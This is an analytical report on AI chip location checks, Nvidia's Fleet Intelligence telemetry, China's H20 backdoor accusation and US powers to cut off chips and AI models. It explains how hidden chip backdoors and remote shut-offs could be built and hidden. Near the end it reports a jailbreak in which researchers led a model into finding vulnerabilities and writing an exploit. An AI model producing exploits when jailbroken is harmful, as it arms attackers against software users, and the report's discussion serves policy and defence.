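Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that across more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. CSET recommends pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads, and considers the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

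Earlier estimates suggested the checks would be very cheap. Transformer, citing the think tank IAPS, reports that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million. The 100 to 500 landmark servers needed worldwide would cost about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. CSIS repeats these figures but adds continuing work on audits, incident response and export paperwork.

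The benefit is harder to estimate. CSET expects the checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise calls the amount of smuggling they would deter "unknowable". One estimate is that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, but nobody knows how many cases remain undetected. CSET also warns that the method's serious shortcomings have received too little attention. Allies would therefore give up data for a useful but limited enforcement tool.

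CSET's proposed design would also concentrate that data. A single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties, would know every chip's intended location and keep checking it, even after several resales. This would make it harder for a reseller to claim it had lost track of a chip, but the body would need a list of where allied countries' accelerators are supposed to be.

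### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia will require non-US neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, which collects far more than a ping does because Nvidia designed it to help customers find faults and idle capacity. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings to Nvidia's cloud, and the customer sees them on a dashboard.

Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data and the reason for collecting each item. The left column below summarises the list, and the right column shows what an outsider with access could infer.

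| Data collected | What an outsider could infer |
|---|---|
| Serial numbers of accelerators and disks; a machine identity that survives restarts | The size of the cluster, its growth, and whether parts have moved |
| Public and private network addresses, and machine names | Approximate location, network layout, and sometimes a machine's purpose |
| Driver, firmware and operating-system versions; time of last restart | Which machines lack security fixes, and when maintenance happens |
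| Utilisation, memory use, power draw and total energy | Periods of heavy use, and spare capacity |
| Activity of the circuits for different kinds of arithmetic | Whether the work looks like AI or scientific simulation |
| Traffic between chips | Whether many chips are working on one job |
| Memory errors, overheating and failed links | How much of the cluster is unreliable |

The listed telemetry doesn't include a customer's prompts, files or trained models, so Nvidia wouldn't receive a hospital's patient records, for example. Nvidia also says the agent is read-only, so it can't change a server's settings or act as a kill switch.

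How the tool establishes location is less clear. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that it uses communications latency, but Nvidia's list includes neither latency nor coordinates. Nvidia's servers might measure the delay themselves when an agent connects. A public network address also gives a rough location. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes how customers can sort their machines by data centre or country, but customers choose these labels, so they are weak evidence of where a dishonest customer's machines are.

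Fleet Intelligence can attest Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which makes their identities harder to fake. It can monitor chips of the H100's generation but not attest them. A European neocloud with H100s would send Nvidia a detailed record of its activity but weaker proof of which chips it has. CSET found that inventory software in general falls short on security, and Fleet Intelligence resembles such software unless it also uses timing.

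By default, Nvidia keeps the data for 365 days, though customers can change this. A year of readings can show much more than one day's. Suppose that a national laboratory rents 4,000 accelerators, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and their AI circuits are busy 40% of the time for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. The total is roughly:

4,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 million ≈ 8 × 10²⁴ operations

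Heavy traffic between a laboratory's chips would suggest that they were working on a single job. An analyst could then estimate the scale of the laboratory's new AI model before anyone announced it. The estimate would be rough, because a busy circuit does not always run at full speed, but a foreign ministry or a commercial rival would still want it.

Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the data. It says it will collect anonymous fault data from all its customers to predict failures, which should benefit them. But a supplier that knows how heavily a customer uses its chips has an advantage when negotiating the next sale.

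### Why sensitive sites are a special case

Intelligence agencies have long studied who communicates with whom, and when, without reading the messages. Telemetry would allow similar analysis of computing. If a military cluster suddenly runs all night, the military might be preparing for an operation or processing the results of one. The size of an intelligence service's cluster would reveal something about the service's budget and priorities.

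Removing names from the data may not be enough to hide sensitive locations. In January 2018, researchers noticed that a map of anonymized, combined exercise routes published by the fitness company Strava showed the outlines of military bases in places such as Syria and Afghanistan, because soldiers had been recording their runs.

Governments other than the United States might also exploit the data. A database of allied clusters, with their network addresses and outdated software, would help any hacker choose targets. CSIS warns that chips which regularly "call home" create openings for surveillance or sabotage. Even an ally that trusts Washington completely might worry about China breaking into the database.

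Washington can probably estimate the size of a large allied cluster without Fleet Intelligence, because Nvidia already has sales records and American satellites can photograph data centres and their power equipment. Telemetry mainly adds information about what the cluster does from day to day, which is much harder to see from outside.

A defence ministry that isn't subject to Nvidia's requirement would still be using monitored machines, perhaps without knowing it, if it rented capacity from a neocloud. Before signing a contract, its officials would need to ask what data the neocloud sends to Nvidia.

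Air-gapped sites can't answer pings or stream telemetry, and connecting them for a location check would remove the protection that isolation provides. According to Nvidia's notes on the software, the Fleet Intelligence agent has an offline mode that writes readings to local files. The site's security officers would still have to decide whether the files were safe to release, and someone would have to carry them out.

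### How the data could reach the US government

For neoclouds, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is openly meant to serve BIS audits. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said whether BIS will get the data outside audits, or what happens to companies that refuse the tool.

Alongside the requirement, Nvidia announced a national-security team with "deep experience from prior government positions", which will deal with the US intelligence community. Nvidia has given no indication that the team will pass on customers' telemetry, but an allied security service would notice that the company that monitors data centres in its country is also building closer ties with American intelligence.

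The US government also has ways to compel disclosure. Export law may be the simplest way, because American exporters must keep transaction records for five years and show them to BIS on request. Whether telemetry collected after a sale counts as such a record is unclear, but a court could also enforce an ordinary subpoena for Nvidia's business records.

Europeans more often cite the CLOUD Act. Congress passed it in 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to hand over emails stored in Ireland. The Act requires providers of communications or remote computing services under US jurisdiction to comply with valid orders for data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. Keeping telemetry on a server in Frankfurt would therefore not protect it from such an order if Nvidia controlled the server.

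To obtain data under the CLOUD Act, officials need a warrant, court order or subpoena, depending on the data, and the company can object. But the Act's special procedure for conflicts with foreign law covers only countries that have an agreement with the United States. Fleet Intelligence may not be the kind of service the Act covers, although a cloud that stores and processes customers' readings probably qualifies.

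In June 2025, Microsoft France's head of legal affairs, Anton Carniaux, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's agreement. He added that it had never happened. Nvidia would struggle to give a stronger guarantee about telemetry.

The dispute continues. On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the German magazine Dr. Web covered it in Seyfferth (2026), *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten*. It also carried a headline about Secretary of State Marco Rubio having American diplomats defend the CLOUD Act.

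Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act would worry an intelligence service more. Congress passed it in 2008 and has renewed and amended it several times. It lets the US government target foreigners abroad for intelligence purposes and compel communications companies to help. A special court approves the general rules each year but does not approve individual targets. The companies must keep the surveillance secret, so an allied ministry would probably never find out about it.

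In 2024 Congress expanded the range of companies that must help with Section 702 surveillance to cover many that have access to equipment that carries or stores communications. That makes it easier to bring a cloud service like Nvidia's within the law. Still, Section 702 surveillance typically collects communications linked to identifiers such as email addresses, and no public ruling shows whether the government could use it to collect readings from a foreign ministry's chips.

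In its 2020 *Schrems II* judgment, the EU Court of Justice struck down an agreement for transferring personal data to the United States, partly because Section 702 did not limit surveillance enough or give Europeans adequate legal remedies. The EU and the United States replaced the agreement in 2023. Most chip telemetry is not personal data, so the judgment supports the fear of American access more than it supports a legal argument against Fleet Intelligence.

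### Why assurances may not be enough

Allies also have historical reasons to be suspicious. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 2020 the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages. The targets included NATO members Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey. The Germans left the operation in the 1990s, but the CIA continued until 2018.

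The Crypto AG case is more relevant to closed firmware than to telemetry, because Crypto AG's machines contained a backdoor, whereas Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence publicly and lists what it collects. The case still shows that an intelligence agency may consider a trusted supplier worth owning, that customers can fail to notice for decades, and that buying from a neutral country doesn't guarantee protection against this.

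In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents on American surveillance. Some listed 38 embassies and missions as targets, including those of France, Italy, Japan and South Korea. That October, *Der Spiegel* reported that the agency had targeted Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. Merkel responded that spying among friends was unacceptable.

German prosecutors dropped their investigation into the alleged US tapping of Chancellor Merkel's phone in 2015 for lack of usable evidence. President Obama had promised in 2014 not to monitor the leaders of close allies without a compelling national-security purpose. A later president could withdraw that promise, and it did not protect the ordinary ministries and companies that might run AI chips.

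Critics of location checks have also compared them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US proposal for encryption devices whose keys the government could obtain. The comparison is weak on privacy, because Clipper would have exposed the content of communications and a location check would not. It is stronger on commercial effects, since CSIS reports that European and Asian companies marketed alternatives to Clipper on privacy and sovereignty grounds while American companies lost business.

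### How to reveal less

The first response to these worries is to collect less data. The House committee's narrower test requires only a yes or no, not the chip's utilisation, its neighbours' serial numbers or even its city. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another option, in which neighbouring systems repeatedly confirm that they are still together. An outsider would learn that the systems had not been separated, but not where they were.

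Both methods have gaps. The operator must handle the raw timings and network addresses before reducing them to a yes or no, and an ally can't easily verify that it then deletes them. Neighbouring systems could all be moved together, though that is harder to hide than moving a few chips. A minimal location check also wouldn't limit the data Fleet Intelligence collects, which goes well beyond what the bill requires.

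Nvidia's main reply is that the agent is open source. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone read and modify the code (Nvidia, 2026), and customers can write sample output to a local file to see what the agent collects. A European security agency could check the agent far more thoroughly than the closed firmware underneath.

But the agent's code shows only what data it sends, not who at Nvidia looks at the data, what Nvidia combines it with, or whether a court has ordered Nvidia to copy it. An ally could modify the agent to send less, but Nvidia might not accept the modified version for a neocloud that must use the tool. Publishing a list of the few fields an audit needs, and making the rest optional, would address more of the objection than open code does.

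The host country could also run the landmark servers. Japan, for example, could time the replies from chips in Japan, keep the raw data, and send BIS a signed statement that each chip had passed. Twenty servers at $25,000 a year each would cost only $500,000 a year. Renting servers from American cloud companies would be easier, but it would put the timings back under their control. The H100 demonstration that Transformer describes used Google's cloud.

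The United States would have difficulty trusting the host, because a dishonest operator could report a shorter delay than it measured and so falsely confirm a chip's location. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) partly addresses this problem with a method of combining internet delays that still works when a large fraction of the participants cheat. Several countries could run servers for one another, so that no single government could falsify the result. However, each operator would see its own server's timings, so including an American server would give some of the raw data back to the United States.

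CSET recommends that a trusted third party, certified by BIS, run both the landmark servers and the servers that report results. An allied public agency might be able to do this, but BIS would still decide whether to certify it and could presumably withdraw the certification. Servers run by the host country would therefore limit what Washington sees without giving the host the final say over whether its chips pass the location check.

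The bill's supporters point to on-site audits for air-gapped sites. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, stresses that companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are. Allied militaries already have some experience with inspections, because the US Defense Department checks on some of the weapons it sells abroad. Nvidia also says it will keep visiting customers' sites itself.

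Inspections allow a military data centre to keep its network closed, but an inspector inside may learn more than any ping could reveal, including the site's layout, its staff and the other equipment in the room. Inspectors from the host country, with security clearance, could count the chips and report only the result. BIS would then have to rely on an ally's own reports about its most secret sites, and neither government would know whether a chip had left between visits.

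## China's 2025 complaint about the Nvidia H20

China has objected to governance features in American chips far more openly than any US ally. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia developed for the Chinese market as a weaker version of the H100. The CAC offered no technical evidence, and China had commercial reasons to complain. But part of the complaint applies equally to buyers in Japan or Germany, who also can't fully check what Nvidia's chips can do.

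### How the dispute began

The CAC based its case on statements by Americans. In early May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, described plans for a bill to track exported chips and stop them from booting if they were not properly licensed. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. Blocking unlicensed chips would be harder, but Foster wanted to start discussing it with chipmakers. The Chip Security Act, which followed that month, required location checks and left any means of restricting chips to a later study.

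The US government banned H20 sales to China in April, then reversed the ban in July. Nvidia ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from TSMC, according to a Reuters report cited in DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and control them remotely. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Two days later, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips.

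In a statement the following week, the CAC said that Nvidia's chips had serious security issues, that US lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. It did not name the experts. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting materials.

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), which translates the statement, puts the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review was a greater risk to Nvidia, though the CAC had not announced one. In 2023 the American memory maker Micron failed such a review within eight weeks, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products.

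State media added to the pressure on 1 August with a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?", which demanded "convincing security proofs", as Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust* reported. News organisations around the world attributed it to the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, but it never appeared in the printed paper, according to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese journalism. A young editor posted it on the paper's WeChat account with a chatty video. A social media post could embarrass Nvidia without signalling the leadership's settled view, as a printed commentary would have, so Beijing still had room to back down.

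### What China published as evidence

The most detailed version of the accusation came on 10 August in *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The piece describes several ways to build a remote shut-off. An extra circuit in the H20's power-management module could cut the power after, for example, 500 hours of use. Altered boot firmware could check the chip's location or authorisation and refuse to start. A driver update could also deliver a shut-off command, because customers need to install updates to use new features of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

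These methods are plausible, and the second resembles licensing designs that CNAS and others have proposed. Yuyuan Tantian relied heavily on CNAS's 2024 report, which found that leading chips already had many of the functions needed for governance. But Yuyuan Tantian reported no test of an H20. Its example of a 500-hour timer is unlikely, since Chinese companies had used H20s since 2024 and a chip in constant use would reach 500 hours in three weeks. Their use of the chips doesn't rule out a longer timer or a secret trigger.

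| Claim | Published support | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| US lawmakers want tracking in exported chips | Bills in both houses of Congress | True |
| Tracking technology is mature | Foster and independent experts, in Reuters' May report | Largely true, though not yet in broad use at the time |
| Remote shut-off technology is mature | Unnamed American experts; possible designs | Overstated: Reuters called blocking unlicensed chips more complex than tracking |
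| The H20 contains a backdoor | No firmware sample, circuit image, network recording or test result | Unproven |

The first two claims show that someone could add tracking to a chip and that some American politicians wanted to, but not that Nvidia had done so. Yuyuan Tantian also said the Chip Security Act would require backdoors, although a location check set out in a public statute would not be hidden.

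### What Nvidia denied

Nvidia replied on the day of the summons that its chips have no backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them", according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025). On 5 August it published a longer answer in English and Chinese, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* noted. The post was meant for lawmakers in Washington as well as customers in China.

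Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that such controls exist and argues that nobody should build them. Nvidia says its processors run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, so a built-in kill switch would be a "gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake and cites the failure of the 1990s Clipper chip as a warning.

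This argument is strongest against a secret or hard-wired switch and weaker against an operating licence that the buyer knows about. But a licensing scheme would also have a single point of failure, because a hacker who disabled the licensing server for long enough could stop every chip that depended on it.

Nvidia also responded to people who cited phone-tracking apps as a model. It said that "optional software features, controlled by the user" are not hardware backdoors, and that it supported monitoring tools used with the customer's knowledge and consent. Its later Fleet Intelligence requirement doesn't contradict the denial, because the tool is neither secret nor a kill switch. But the requirement makes monitoring mandatory for non-US neoclouds, which removes one of the protections Nvidia had used to distinguish acceptable software from hardware backdoors.

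### Trackers in the boxes

On 13 August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. Two people with direct knowledge, cited in Reuters' *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025), said the trackers went only into selected shipments under investigation, to catch chips on their way to China. Five people in the server supply chain knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers, usually hidden in the packaging. Two of them said that in one 2024 case there were large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers.

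BIS is typically involved in the tracking, sometimes with the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. Agents may get a judge's warrant or only administrative approval, and they don't always tell the company whose goods they track. Dell said it was not aware of such a government programme, and Super Micro would not discuss its security practices. Reuters could not establish how often authorities had used trackers on chip shipments or when they started. The general method dates back to at least 1985, when customs officers put a tracker in a crate from Hughes Aircraft.

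A tracker in a shipment is a separate device with its own transmitter. It doesn't use Nvidia's keys, can't disable the chip, and is useless once someone finds and removes it. Two China-based resellers told Reuters they routinely searched diverted servers for trackers. A location feature in a chip or its firmware would be in every unit and remain after resale.

The trackers therefore don't support the CAC's claim about the H20. They may be weak evidence against it, because investigators who could locate any chip through a hidden feature would have less reason to hide trackers, some as large as a smartphone, in boxes. But an intelligence agency might keep such a feature secret from customs investigators.

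US agencies sometimes add hidden devices to commercial equipment without telling the buyer. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described the National Security Agency intercepting network equipment on its way to customers and installing surveillance implants. An honest company in Malaysia or Singapore could receive a server with a hidden tracker because investigators suspected its reseller. An allied defence ministry that found an unexplained transmitter in a new server would have to treat it as a security breach, whatever its purpose.

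### China's interests and its purchases

China was trying to replace Nvidia's chips with its own. The Ministry of State Security's warning had recommended domestic chips ten days before the summons. China Daily's *US putting its old-generation chips on Chinese table* (2025) presented the H20's return as an attempt to stop Ascend, Huawei's line of accelerators. Yuyuan Tantian's complaint reads more like an argument for a rival product than a security warning, because it called the H20 slow and inefficient as well as unsafe and concluded that customers could choose not to buy it.

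Remarks by American officials had made the suspicion easier to believe. According to Geopolitechs, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had publicly described the H20 as far from advanced and said selling it could limit Huawei's growth in China. ThePrint's *China doesn’t trust Nvidia chips* reported that Chinese analysts called the chip a trap to prolong dependence on American technology. They also accused the United States of hypocrisy for restricting Huawei on security grounds.

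Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that the authorities had sent notices to a range of companies over the previous few weeks, warning most strongly about government and national-security work. Nvidia later reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter ending in October 2025, which it blamed on geopolitics and Chinese competition.

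The United States began considering licences for the more powerful H200 case by case in January 2026. The first H200s had reached China by late August, when Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from the country, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. It nevertheless sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it told investors that it had stopped shipping them. Nvidia gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

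That $2.4 billion was about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter, which was $107.6 billion according to *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026). China had supplied 13% of the company's total revenue in the year to January 2025. The backdoor complaint can't explain the whole decline, because Washington banned, allowed and licensed different chips over the same period while Chinese alternatives improved.

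The 2026 purchases also cast doubt on how seriously Beijing took its accusation. The H20 and H200 belong to the same generation, so a fear of backdoors in one should extend to the other. Perhaps Beijing thought the risk acceptable for private companies but not for government work, which would fit the August 2025 notices. Or perhaps it objected mainly to buying a weak chip and minded less when Washington offered a stronger one. The CAC is not known to have published any finding that would settle the question.

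China's motives are a good reason to distrust claims that rest only on its word, such as the claim that the H20 has serious security issues, but not to dismiss claims that others can check. Researchers who studied the H100's security system, for example, also found much closed code and many registers whose purpose Nvidia had not explained. Nvidia's denial deserves the same scrutiny, since China had brought it $17 billion in revenue the previous year.

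### Why a denial can't settle the matter

Nvidia's denial may well be true, but customers have no way to check it. *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少* (Ma and Wu, 2025), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Liu Xinran, a security researcher at a Beijing university. Liu says most of the H20's design is secret and its key drivers and firmware are closed, so outsiders can't quickly verify what it does.

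Nvidia might also be unaware of a backdoor in its chips. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, told the *Global Times* that American intelligence could plant one without the manufacturer's help. He claimed that American intelligence had once broken into an American disk maker to put malicious code in new drives. Zhou sells security products and offered no evidence about Nvidia, but he is right that a backdoor could be planted without the manufacturer's help. A company can vouch only for what it knows, and a court or intelligence agency might forbid it to reveal some of what it knows.

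Ordinary testing doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a backdoor can stay inactive until it receives a secret trigger. If the trigger is a random 128-bit number, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and someone testing a billion a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Passing a million tests would therefore be almost no evidence that a chip lacks this kind of backdoor.

Better evidence would start with independent experts reviewing the firmware source code for every processor on the chip. They could look for hidden commands, undisclosed network connections and conditions under which the firmware disables the chip. They might still miss a deliberate flaw disguised as an ordinary programming mistake. They would also need to know that the code Nvidia showed them is the code it ships.

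Reproducible builds address that last problem. The reviewers compile the source code themselves, using the same tools and settings as Nvidia, and check whether the result matches the released firmware bit for bit. They would have to leave Nvidia's signature out of the comparison, because only Nvidia can make it, and would need a decrypted copy of any encrypted firmware. Even a large manufacturer may find this difficult. British reviewers had trouble matching Huawei's source code to its products. A match would cover only one firmware version, so the reviewers would have to repeat the work after every update.

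A customer could then use attestation to check that its own chips run the reviewed firmware. But the chip produces the attestation report, so a chip with a malicious circuit could report the right fingerprint while running other code. Checking the circuits requires hardware sampling. A laboratory picks chips at random, strips them layer by layer, photographs the circuits under an electron microscope and compares the images with the design files. This destroys the sampled chips, and Nvidia would have to share the design files, which are among its most valuable secrets.

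The number of samples depends on how many chips an attacker has altered. If a fraction *f* of a large fleet contains the extra circuit, the chance that *n* random samples include at least one altered chip is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a government owned 10,000 accelerators and someone had altered 1% of them, testing 300 would give a 95% chance of picking an altered one, but would destroy about $9 million worth of chips at $30,000 each. If only ten chips had been altered, the chance would fall to about 26%. Sampling works best against a backdoor in the standard design, because every chip would contain it and a few samples would be enough. But the laboratory would still have to recognise the backdoor among tens of billions of transistors, and some alterations barely change a circuit's appearance.

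None of these methods can prove that a chip has no backdoor, but together they would make one much harder to hide and give an ally evidence beyond the manufacturer's assurances. Several countries could share the cost through a joint laboratory. Nvidia would have more reason to cooperate with allies than with Beijing, since a Chinese review could expose its design secrets to a government that promotes Huawei's competing chips.

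### How much applies to allies

Allies face the same closed firmware and American signing key as China, but they have less reason to fear a backdoor in the standard hardware. Yuyuan Tantian argued that a shut-off in the H20 would cause no "collateral damage" because Nvidia sold the chip almost only to China. Japan and Germany mostly buy the same models as American companies, so a timer built into every chip of those models would also stop American data centres. Buying the same models protects allies less against firmware or licences that can single out chips by their identity numbers.

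US allies also have less reason than China to fear American intentions. Washington openly tries to limit China's computing power, and Foster wanted to block chips that lacked proper export authorisation. A South Korean company that buys chips legally is not the target today, but it would still have reason to worry about features that a later administration could use differently.

Allies could also object without claiming that anything is hidden. They could oppose an announced feature, such as an operating licence, because someone else would control it. The CAC had to allege a secret feature in a chip already on sale, and it published no proof. An ally's objection would be easier to defend because the control would be openly part of the design.

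It is unclear whether any allied official or company has cited the Chinese complaint. The German technology site heise online covered it in *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, but covering the complaint doesn't mean endorsing it. An ally would probably avoid relying on the CAC, because Washington could dismiss the objection as Chinese propaganda. Nvidia's own post against kill switches would be more useful to quote, because its argument doesn't depend on Chinese government claims.

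## Disablement and the record of US cut-offs

A buyer in Munich or Osaka can worry about US authority to disable chips even without suspecting a hidden circuit. An accelerator bought this month may well still be running in 2030, after a new American president has taken office, and nobody in Washington can say today how that president would use a power to disable it.

Allies also object that governance features would make it more tempting for the US to cut them off. An embargo on chip sales to Germany would cost Nvidia a lot of money, take months to have an effect, and harm hospitals as much as ministries. Some proposals would build expiring operating licences into chips. Refusing to renew them would cost much less at first, because the customer has already paid for the chips, and it could target a single laboratory and take effect within days. An administration might consider slowing one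 ministry's chips for a week over a tax on American technology companies, even if it would never impose an embargo for that reason.

Small yearly risks add up over the life of a chip. If Washington had a 2% chance of disabling a given ally's chips in any one year, the chance that it would do so at least once in five years would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. If a more precise and easier-to-use tool raised the yearly chance to 5%, the five-year chance would be about 23%. The yearly figures are invented, and part of the allies' problem is that nobody can estimate the real ones with any confidence.

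This objection has two good answers. First, a power that is easier to use may also do less damage each time, and an ally might prefer a week of slow chips to a year without deliveries. Second, a single use would frighten Nvidia's customers everywhere, which should deter any US government that wants to sell American technology. How much it would deter them depends on how US governments behave when they hold a similar power. Washington is not publicly known to have remotely disabled hardware that an ally owned, so the evidence has to come from cases involving AI models, sanctions, weapons and intelligence.

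### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. It did not detail the security concern. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, the company switched off both models for everyone,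 including Americans.

The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which every other model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison.

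The legal method is relevant to owners of American chips. Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, the same kind of private order that stopped Nvidia's top chips going to China in 2022. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two novel steps. Commerce treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, and it treated use of the model over the internet as an export. Companies had long relied on three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote access to cloud software was not an export. One of the order's two legal grounds concerned military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the order also covered civilian programmers in Britain.

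The June letter suggests that officials who wanted to treat renewing a chip's operating licence as an export would find a way to do so, though the courts may yet disagree. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

### What the allies asked for

Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one, according to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. An administration official told the *New York Post* that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical", as reposted in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). Both sources were unnamed and neither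 remark was a formal reply, but Britain got no exemption.

The official's reasoning had some merit, because if the danger was a jailbreak that Chinese hackers might use, British accounts could leak as easily as others. But an ally that had expected its status to matter in an emergency learned that it might not.

The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Other leaders were blunter at the G7 summit in Évian that week. President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy these companies' models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch", and some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch", DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reported. Canada's prime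 minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned against relying on a single provider.

These are the clearest allied objections on record to US power to cut off AI. They concerned AI models, so applying them to chips is an inference, though a fairly safe one in Macron's case, because his argument covered any product that a foreign government can stop after the sale.

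### Who lost what, and for how long

Some accounts overstated the damage. TNW's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) listed NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the bodies that Anthropic had to cut off. ENISA probably had no access yet. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* described an offer in early June whose terms were still under discussion, and a later article, TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, refers only to an agreement in principle. The claim about NATO may be right, but it rests on one passing mention.

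TNW also wrote that British hospitals and financial firms found their tools disabled without warning. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few of them can have relied on it much. Older Claude models kept working. TNW's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* cites a Bloomberg report that some of the roughly 200 organisations with an earlier preview of Mythos also kept their access.

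Anthropic restored access in stages, starting with US organisations. On 26 June a second letter from Commerce let it restore Mythos 5 to certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees. Bove (2026) counts more than 100 companies and federal agencies in that group in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, and Chatham House notes in *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) that all of them were American. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its international partners, and ENISA did not begin testing the model until September.

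The US government lifted the restrictions under an agreement with Anthropic to which the allies who had lost access were not parties. Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

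### What the allies did next

Allies mostly asked for better access to American AI. The National (2026) reported that the G7 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which approved countries or companies could use the most advanced models despite US restrictions, and that European leaders lobbied to be included. This is hard to reconcile with Macron's threat not to buy. It suggests that allies disliked going without American AI more than they disliked depending on Washington.

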